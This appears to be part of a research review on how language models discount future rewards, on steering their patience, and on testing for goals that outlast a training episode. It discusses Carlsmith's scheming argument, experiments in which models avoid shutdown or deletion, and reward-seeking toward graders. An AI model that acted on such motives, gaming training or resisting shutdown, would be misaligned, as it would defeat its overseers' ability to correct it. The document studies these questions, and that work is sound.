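### Discount rates that depend on the test

The same team measured discounting with the 27-question survey that Ozer and Nti also used. They gave it to two related models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to a Claude and a Gemini model. The hyperbolic parameter k was between 0.0016 and 0.0041 per day, about an eighth to a third of the 0.013 for a human control group. At these values, a payment a year away keeps 40% to 63% of its value for the models and 17% for the people.

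In a second method, the researchers kept each question's early payment and delay fixed and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the early payment, at which the model switched. This gave Qwen3-4B a median k of 0.018, seven times its questionnaire result and higher than the human figure. Its k for single questions went as high as 0.657.

When allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B had a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 without reasoning. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, explaining that it could use the money immediately. Its answers sometimes contradicted its reasoning. While playing a heroin user, for example, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait.

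Qwen3-8B reacted to the heroin role in the opposite way. When it reasoned first, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about building better habits. During the search it even chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take $54 at once, and wrote that waiting might help with impulse control. It probably answered this way because its training data included many accounts of recovery from addiction.

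The finding that models discount 3 to 8 times less steeply than people therefore holds for one questionnaire, and an observer could not use it to predict the same models' answers to slightly different offers.

### Choices under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum ($100,000 to $500,000) in 10 years. Many prompts told the model to choose whatever gave the greatest benefit by a stated deadline. When the deadline is 1, 2 or 5 years away, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so the researchers call that choice coherent.

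| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

(The figures show how often each model chose the payment due in 10 years.)

When the 10-year payment could not arrive before the deadline, the model from the patching experiments chose it about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. It chose the same payment in both orders in at most 6% of cases. Without a deadline, it chose the 10-year payment 96% of the time, and order hardly mattered. An observer who saw only the figures for both orders combined might think the model was moderately patient at deadlines where its answers carried almost no information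 about its time preferences.

The ordinary Qwen3-4B became more likely to choose the 10-year payment as the deadline moved from 6 months to 5 years. Most of its choices at 2 and 5 years were mistakes, although the trend looks like a graded response to time.

Among the other 29 models, only large commercial ones reached 95% to 100% coherence: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%.

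The researchers suspect that the Claude models followed a rule of thumb, taking the early payment whenever the deadline was under 10 years. They point out that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments arrive in time. But a model that correctly worked out which payments arrive in time would also switch at 10 years, when the later payment is due. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters could move the later payment to 7 years and set a deadline of 8. A model that checks the dates should then choose the later payment, while one with a fixed 10-year rule would still take the early one.

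Even perfect coherence here would show only that a model can use a deadline it has been given.

### Steering a model towards the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a steering vector by taking the average difference in layer 26 activity between the long-term and short-term answers. They added it at various layers and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer's text on 20 new questions. The best setting, at layer 22, multiplied the odds of the long-term text relative to the short-term text by about 3.4.

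That factor comes from a score equal to the average log-probability per token of the long-term text minus that of the short-term text. The score rose from 0.17 to 1.39, an increase of 1.22, and e^1.22 is about 3.4. The factor therefore applies to an average token and does not give the change in the odds that the model would choose the long-term option.

Steering also changed the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as how a team should handle a major challenge. Steering in one direction led it to write about resilience and redesign, while steering in the other led it to write about urgent steps and deadlines. At a steering strength of 60, its text became incoherent.

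The probe was most accurate at layer 26, but steering had more effect at layer 19. At a strength of 20, the vector raised the score to 0.72 at layer 19 and only 0.40 at layer 26. The layer where researchers can best read a concept is therefore not always the one where changing it has the most effect. Steering at an earlier layer also gives the change more layers to act through, so the gap alone doesn't show that the two layers have different functions.

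In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) ran a larger experiment with questions about money. They built a vector for Qwen3-32B, a model eight times the size, from answers on topics such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and where it wants to be in 10 years. They then asked the model which of two offers the user should take, one early and one later. The delays ranged from an hour to 10 years, and the later sum was 1 to 100 times the early one. From the model's answers, they estimated the multiple at which it would be indifferent between the two offers.

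| Steering at layer 40 | Average multiple needed to wait | Share of later payments chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.3 | 36% |
| None | 2.7 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.1 | 80% |

The effect was largest for long delays. With a 10-year delay, the model steered towards the short term chose the early sum even over 100 times as much, the highest multiple offered. When steered towards the long term, it would wait for less than 1.8 times the early sum. Random vectors of the same size had smaller effects, with no consistent direction, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

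This is the best evidence so far that something inside a model affects its answers about delay across different kinds of question. Mráz and Shenk caution that their long-term answers were also more abstract and less urgent than the short-term ones, so the vector may reflect those differences too. The strongest push was large, at more than a third of the normal size of the model's activity. Mráz and Shenk did not test whether telling the model to think long-term would have the same effect. Since the prompt asked what the user should do, steering may have changed the model's idea of good advice.

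They also steered the model while it planned trips for 180 requests. A moderate push towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that its plans passed, and a push towards the short term lowered it. A very strong long-term push made the plans worse. The vector might therefore affect planning as well as preference, but the overall score doesn't show which checks improved.

### Risk and patience

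In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) steered several models along a different direction, which they found by comparing cautious and risk-seeking answers. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the discount rate implied by the models' choices, and steering towards caution raised it. This is the opposite of the usual correlation in people, where those who are more cautious tend to be more patient. In a talk with a similar title, Leng (2026) suggests that risk and patience are linked differently inside models than in people.

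Doubt about the later payment is a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has no time preference and thinks that $120 promised in a year has an 80% chance of arriving. Its choice between that and $100 now depends on its attitude to risk. If it values money in proportion to the sum, the later payment is worth $96 to it, so it takes the $100. If it likes risk and values money as the square of the sum, waiting is worth 0.8 × 120² = 11,520, compared with 100² = 10,000 for taking the money now, so it waits.

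The result fits what Cook and colleagues found in Phi 4, where a vector for risk tolerance changed the implied discount factor. Any vector for patience might therefore work partly by making the model more willing to take risks. Experimenters could check by applying the vector while the model chooses between lotteries that pay out immediately. If its choices changed, the vector would be affecting more than time preference.

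### What would separate patience from self-control

None of these experiments distinguishes patience from self-control. They all use single questions or written plans, so the model never has to wait while an early reward remains available. Steering towards the long term could make the model wait by raising the value it places on later outcomes, strengthening a process that resists early ones, or reducing doubt.

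A better experiment would find a component that helps an agent wait, weaken it, and compare choices where the agent can take the early reward immediately with choices where both rewards are far off. In the two-system model of the doughnut and the smoothie, the short-sighted system gives little weight to distant rewards, so the other system has almost nothing to overrule when both rewards are far off.

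| What the component does | Effect of weakening it when the early reward is available now | Effect when both rewards are far off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives weight to later outcomes (patience) | Agent takes the earlier reward more often | Agent takes the earlier reward more often |
| Overrules an impulse (self-control) | Agent takes the earlier reward more often | Little change |
| Compares the sizes of rewards | Agent makes more mistakes | Agent makes more mistakes, even with equal delays |

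The second pattern would be good evidence of self-control if researchers also found the impulse being controlled. This would be activity that favours the early reward and grows as the reward gets closer, and removing it would make the agent wait more often. Not finding it would mean little unless the task contained something that tempted the agent.

Such a component may be hard to find in a large model. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their patching on nine Qwen3 models, the most important attention layers were always about 60% to 70% of the way through the model. But copying a single attention layer restored around 90% of the difference in the smallest models and only 20% to 30% in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable because some of those models barely distinguished the two prompts. If the trend continues, researchers will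 have to alter many components together in frontier models, which makes it harder to change an agent's patience without affecting its other abilities.

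## Testing for goals that outlast the task

Even if researchers could find the parts of a model that make it wait, they would still need to know how far ahead it cares about outcomes. To test for goals that outlast the task, an experimenter has to know when the task ends for training purposes, and then offer the agent something that comes after that point.

### Where an episode ends

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether an advanced AI system might perform well in training to gain power later. He put the chance at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its own training, and learned by standard methods on long real-world tasks. A model that behaved this way would usually need a goal about outcomes later than those that training rewards, so the definition of "later" matters.

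Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction determined by the rewards the model has received. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* defines the incentivised episode as the period after an action in which consequences can still affect these updates, so that training penalises a model for ignoring them. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on what happens after training has finished. It may be much shorter. If a model's reward depends on how many gold coins it collects in ten minutes, and nothing later affects the updates, the episode lasts ten minutes.

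A model trained to collect coins in ten-minute episodes might still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. During the ten minutes, this goal can lead to the same actions and the same reward as wanting coins only until the time runs out. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for caring about what happens in a trillion years, yet some people do care.

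Developers often use "episode" for any natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. That unit may be shorter than the incentivised episode. For example, a language model produces one token at a time, but Carlsmith notes that training also encourages it to use its computation in ways that help with later tokens. In an early experiment, Murphy and co-authors expected fine-tuned language models to look ahead because fine-tuning uses completions of many tokens, not just the next one. These later tokens belong to the same answer, so looking ahead to them does not amount to having a goal that outlasts the task.

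A beyond-episode goal can also be one the developers want. They might reward a model today for actions they predict will raise a company's profit next year, and the model might come to care about that profit. Carlsmith still counts this as a beyond-episode goal, because the reward depends on the prediction and the actual profit has no effect on training.

### Just before and just after the end

Suppose a task ends at step 100. At step 90, an agent can take 10 units of reward immediately or wait for a larger payoff. The table shows how large the later payoff must be for each of three agents to wait. One is the bounded planner described earlier, which gives no weight to reward after step 100. The other two discount exponentially.

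| Agent | Payoff needed at step 100, the last step of the task | Payoff needed at step 101, after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded planner | Just over 10 | No payoff is large enough |
| Discount factor 0.99 per step | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Discount factor 0.9 per step | 28.7 | 31.9 |

During the task, the bounded planner is the most patient of the three agents, and the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is the least patient. An experimenter who measured discount rates only during the task would therefore mistake the bounded planner for the agent with long-term goals.

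A jump in the payoff an agent requires for waiting, right at the end of the task, indicates that it cares less about what happens afterwards. For the two discounters, moving the payoff from step 100 to step 101 raises the required amount by 1% and 11%, the same as any other one-step delay. An agent that doesn't discount during the task, but cares half as much about anything afterwards, would require just over 10 units at step 100 and just over 20 at step 101.

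A cleaner test keeps the payoff at step 100 and changes when the task ends, to step 105 in one version and step 95 in the other. The payoff is ten steps away in both, so no discount function that depends only on the delay can explain a change in the agent's choice. The bounded planner waits for the payoff when the task ends at step 105 and takes the 10 units when it ends at step 95.

Doubt about whether a later reward will arrive could produce the same jump. A perfectly patient agent would still demand more than 100 units if it saw only a 10% chance of receiving anything promised after the task.

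The agent may also have learned a different boundary from the one the experimenter intends. Carlsmith, in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, points out that an episode is a stretch of calendar time, whereas a model may measure time in tokens, simulated steps or clicks. An assistant that learned to finish its work within 100 clicks might care about everything up to the hundredth click. If its user goes on holiday after the fiftieth, it would then care about what happens weeks later, although every training episode lasted only minutes. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal is within-episode only if it is limited to a certain amount of calendar time.

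A goal can also stay within the episode without mentioning time. A model might want its answer to be honest and not care what the answer leads to. It would then ignore payoffs after the task and most payoffs during it.

### How such goals could arise

Carlsmith describes two ways in which training could produce a beyond-episode goal. In the first, the goal arises by itself and survives because it leads to good enough performance. For example, a model that doesn't yet know other episodes exist, and has had few chances to trade coins now for coins later, might come to want coins over all time. Or a model that does science and already understands its training might gradually come to want to learn as much about the universe as it can.

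In the second case, the goal arises because of its effect on performance. Suppose a model understands its training but has a short-term goal that fits the rewards badly, such as satisfying its curiosity during the episode. Training could replace this goal with the one the developers intended. It could also make the model want to satisfy its curiosity long after the episode ends, because a model that wants something later may have a reason to score well now.

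The second route is difficult because training works through tiny changes, each of which has to improve the reward. Making a model's curiosity last slightly longer may give it no new reason to score well. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that any tiny change to his synapses would make him devoted to the distant future. But he doesn't rule the route out, because people have underestimated small steps before, as when they thought eyes could not evolve.

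The main reason to expect the first route is that goals don't usually have a time limit. If a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem, it may still care in the sixth minute whether someone solves it. But training doesn't directly reinforce concern about anything after the episode, and penalises it whenever it lowers reward. For example, a model would score badly if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century.

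Reflection could also extend a goal's time horizon. A model might start with several conflicting impulses that favour collecting coins, and later conclude that it "really" wants coins over all time. Some people have come to very long-term aims this way. Carlsmith warns against relying on the comparison, because many people never reflect like this, and many who do still choose to focus on the near future.

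Developers could use the boundary test for training by offering the model fewer coins in this episode in return for more coins overall, then training it not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this could remove beyond-episode goals that arise before a model understands its training. Once a model does understand its training, it might refuse the offer despite having such a goal, because it expects that accepting would lead training to change its goals. Accepting a real loss is therefore stronger evidence about a model's goals than refusing one.

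According to Carlsmith, the basic argument against beyond-episode goals is as strong for month-long training episodes as for five-minute ones. Training on month-long episodes penalises a model for ignoring the next month, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about the year after. It also penalises the model for sacrificing any reward within the month for the sake of something later.

He still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on longer episodes gets more practice at predicting distant consequences and taking them into account, and a longer-term goal could build on those habits. He also has a vague feeling that a model used to caring about a whole year might drop the time limit altogether, but says he doesn't know how to justify it.

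Year-long episodes are impractical because developers would have to wait a year for each reward. They may instead reward short-term actions that look promising for the long term. This could give the model a long-term goal, though perhaps not the intended one. A judge might see that an action will help the company over three years but miss that it will also harm other people. The judge would then give a model that cares about the harm no more reward than one that doesn't.

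### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test for whether a learner cares only about the present. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on its previous choice, which it can't observe. The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The other player is the learner's past self, whose choice is already made, so a learner that cares only about its present reward should always defect.

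| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2. An exponential discounter should therefore cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should always defect. It failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

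REINFORCE, an ordinary learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they bring higher rewards, passed the test. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and selects among them. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the speed of learning. With large populations and short intervals between selections, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards and the discount factor had not changed.

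The inner algorithm compares actions at a single step, where defecting always gives 1/2 more reward, but the outer loop compares whole learners. Each act of cooperation lowers a learner's reward by 1/2 immediately and raises it by 1 later, so a learner that cooperates with probability p gets an average reward of p/2 − 1/2 per step. The learners that cooperate most therefore get the most reward, and the outer loop copies them.

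Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop selected learners after every step, so longer assessment can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between cooperation and high rewards across the population, which arises because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too.

Separate experiments tested the two mechanisms. In one, an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over an interval led to cooperation only if the interval was longer than one step. The other tested the correlation alone, using Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, this learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

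Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous action were equally likely to be defection or cooperation, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the learner tends to repeat its previous action. During a run of defections, the estimate for defecting falls towards −1/2, and during a run of cooperation, the estimate for cooperating rises towards 0. In the runs that failed the test, the two estimates stayed close together and the learner kept returning to cooperation.

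This learner repeatedly gives up reward in a way that benefits its future self, yet it stores only two numbers, both estimates of immediate reward, and has no representation of the next step. A sacrifice that benefits an agent later is therefore not enough to show that the agent has a goal about later outcomes.

The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the game. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but the next learner to enter that copy gets the benefit. Cooperating no longer improves a learner's score relative to the others, so the outer loop stops selecting for it. Cooperation fell almost to the level without an outer loop, except in small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

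Context swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. In the simulation, showing people an article increases their interest in its topic and affects which kinds of user keep coming back. A system can therefore predict clicks more accurately either by understanding its users or by making them more predictable. Population-based training produced accurate systems sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so a stronger learner might fail a test that a weak one passes.

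The game tests learning algorithms and is hard to apply to a language model that is already trained. A researcher could describe the rules in a prompt, but a model trained on texts about the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate because people in those texts often do. Training the model on the game, rewarding it only for the present step, would be closer to the original test.

### Shutdown, deletion and the final round

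*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a game. The models picked 1, 2 or 3, scored that many points, and were told to maximise their points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty for the model itself: a period of human oversight, a loss of capabilities, less computing power, a shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time. The penalty or benefit ranged from 0 (none) to 10, and the researchers collected 50 answers at each level.

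Avoiding deletion might simply be good strategy, since a deleted model can't score any more points. Suppose a model expects to earn V more points later if it isn't deleted, and picking 3 would get it deleted with probability q. Picking 2 instead gives up one point now but saves qV points on average, so the model should pick 2 if qV is more than 1. With ten more rounds at 3 points each, V is 30, and the model should avoid any chance of deletion above 3.3%. In the last round V is 0, and the model should pick 3 even if deletion is certain.

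The researchers added a sentence saying that this was the final round. If the models had avoided shutdown, deletion and severe restrictions only to keep scoring, their aversion should have become much weaker.

The results mostly did not match the prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 less often than before. GPT-4o reacted less strongly to a loss of computing power, as predicted, but its switching point for oversight fell from about 7 to about 4 on the ten-point scale. Oversight never threatened its score, so a model that cared only about points would have had no reason to become more sensitive to it.

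Mikaelson and colleagues see partial support for the strategic explanation in GPT-5, whose aversion to restrictions on its capabilities was statistically significant in the original game but not in the final round. But the effect barely changed, with each extra level lowering the log-odds of picking 3 by 0.20 in the original game and 0.16 in the final round. With only 10 answers per level in the final round, even an effect of 0.20 would have had a p-value of about 0.06.

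The original prompt also never mentioned further rounds. A model that already assumed the game had only one round had no reason to change its answers when the researchers confirmed this.

The last round of a game doesn't have to be the end of the model, either. A model that wanted something outside the game would still have a reason to avoid deletion in that round, so its aversion should persist. A learned reaction to the word "deletion" should persist too. The results are evidence against a motive confined to the game, but they don't show which of these explanations is right. Other researchers found that one model acted to protect its values even when nobody was going to use it afterwards, so behavior that looks like foresight need not serve any future outcome.

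Some of the answers do look like reactions to words. At level 0, picking 3 leads to no shutdown at all, yet the curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers gives it only about a 10% chance of picking 3 there. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided 3 only once the chance of deletion reached 50%. But it still picked 3 at a 40% chance of deletion, for a single extra point. Either its preference against deletion was weak or it did not treat the threat as real.

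The study covered 48 combinations of model and scenario. Only five showed what the researchers call meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no trade-off. Another measure, transition stability, was poor in 22 combinations (45.8%), which generally means that the share of a given answer did not move steadily in one direction as the stakes rose. The researchers take this as a sign that current models lack unified preferences.

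That figure probably overstates the instability, because chance alone can break a steady pattern. If a model's true probability of picking 3 fell from 50% at one level to 45% at the next, samples of 50 answers at each level would show a rise more than a quarter of the time. Across 11 levels, a model whose preference changes smoothly could easily count as unstable.

### Following instructions or wanting something more

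Two people disagreed online in 2025 about whether current models care about anything beyond their instructions. The sceptic argued that models just try to carry out each instruction. If models liked completing tasks, the sceptic reasoned, they would look for more of them or try to persuade users to provide them, and they do neither. In the sceptic's view, models show very little concern for anything outside their instructions, with few exceptions, such as Claude 3 Opus. The sceptic found this unsurprising, since people want models to be useful.

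The other person, a researcher, had run experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that removed possible explanations one at a time. The researcher thought that neither instruction-following nor confusion could account for the results, and that a full explanation had to include preferences about outcomes beyond the episode. The researcher had also run many other tests and said, without giving details, that one result was that the models would sacrifice reward within the episode. The researcher offered to run any other test the sceptic would find convincing.

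They also disagreed about future systems. The researcher expected models to develop longer-term concerns as they trained on tasks lasting several weeks, because such tasks require longer-term concerns. The sceptic agreed that an agent running for far longer than it did in training might drift, though it might also become incoherent. But the sceptic doubted that developers would need such an agent, since they can start a fresh copy for each piece of work. The researcher thought this would change once developers found a way for models to keep learning from one task to the next.

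The sceptic's observation is good evidence against one goal, a liking for tasks. It is weaker evidence against goals that a model rarely has a chance to pursue. The earlier finding that models' preferences shaped their advice but had little or no effect on their work also fits the sceptic's view, at least for preferred outcomes.

The sacrifices of reward that the researcher mentioned would be stronger evidence, because training penalises exactly that. But the Q-learner made such sacrifices without any goal about the future, and a model might also make them because it thinks the user wants it to. Suppose an agent gives up points during its task, and this brings about some outcome before the task ends. An experimenter could then change one thing at a time and see whether the agent still gives up the points. (The table is an illustration and doesn't report an experiment.)

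| What leads the agent to give up points | The sacrifice no longer affects the outcome | The outcome now comes after the task | The user says the outcome doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal limited to the task | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| A goal that outlasts the task | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Following instructions | Stops | Continues if the instructions cover it | Stops |
| A learned habit | Continues | Continues | Continues |

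These predictions hold only if the agent believes what the experimenter tells it, and models often have reason to doubt a prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instilled beliefs by training a model on invented articles and textbooks rather than by prompting it. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it thinks its grader rewards.

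Researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. The first copy's training text claimed that graders reward a certain programming style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's text swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then used the style in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. Across versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, this gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small.

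A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval now helps it achieve something later. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition covers both. In a list of research questions, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, they say that current models probably seek approval for its own sake, but that all of their results fit either motive.

To tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or only as a means to something later, the list proposes changing whether the model believes graders can affect what it achieves in the long run. If it wants approval for its own sake, its behavior should stay the same. If approval is only a means, the model should lose interest in it once it believes graders can't affect the later outcome. Like moving the end of the task, this changes what is at stake later while keeping the present reward the same.

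A model trained in this way can still form a different belief from the one intended. When the team trained the model Kimi K2.5 on documents saying that developers would remove its knowledge if it scored too well on a test, it sometimes concluded that they had already done so.
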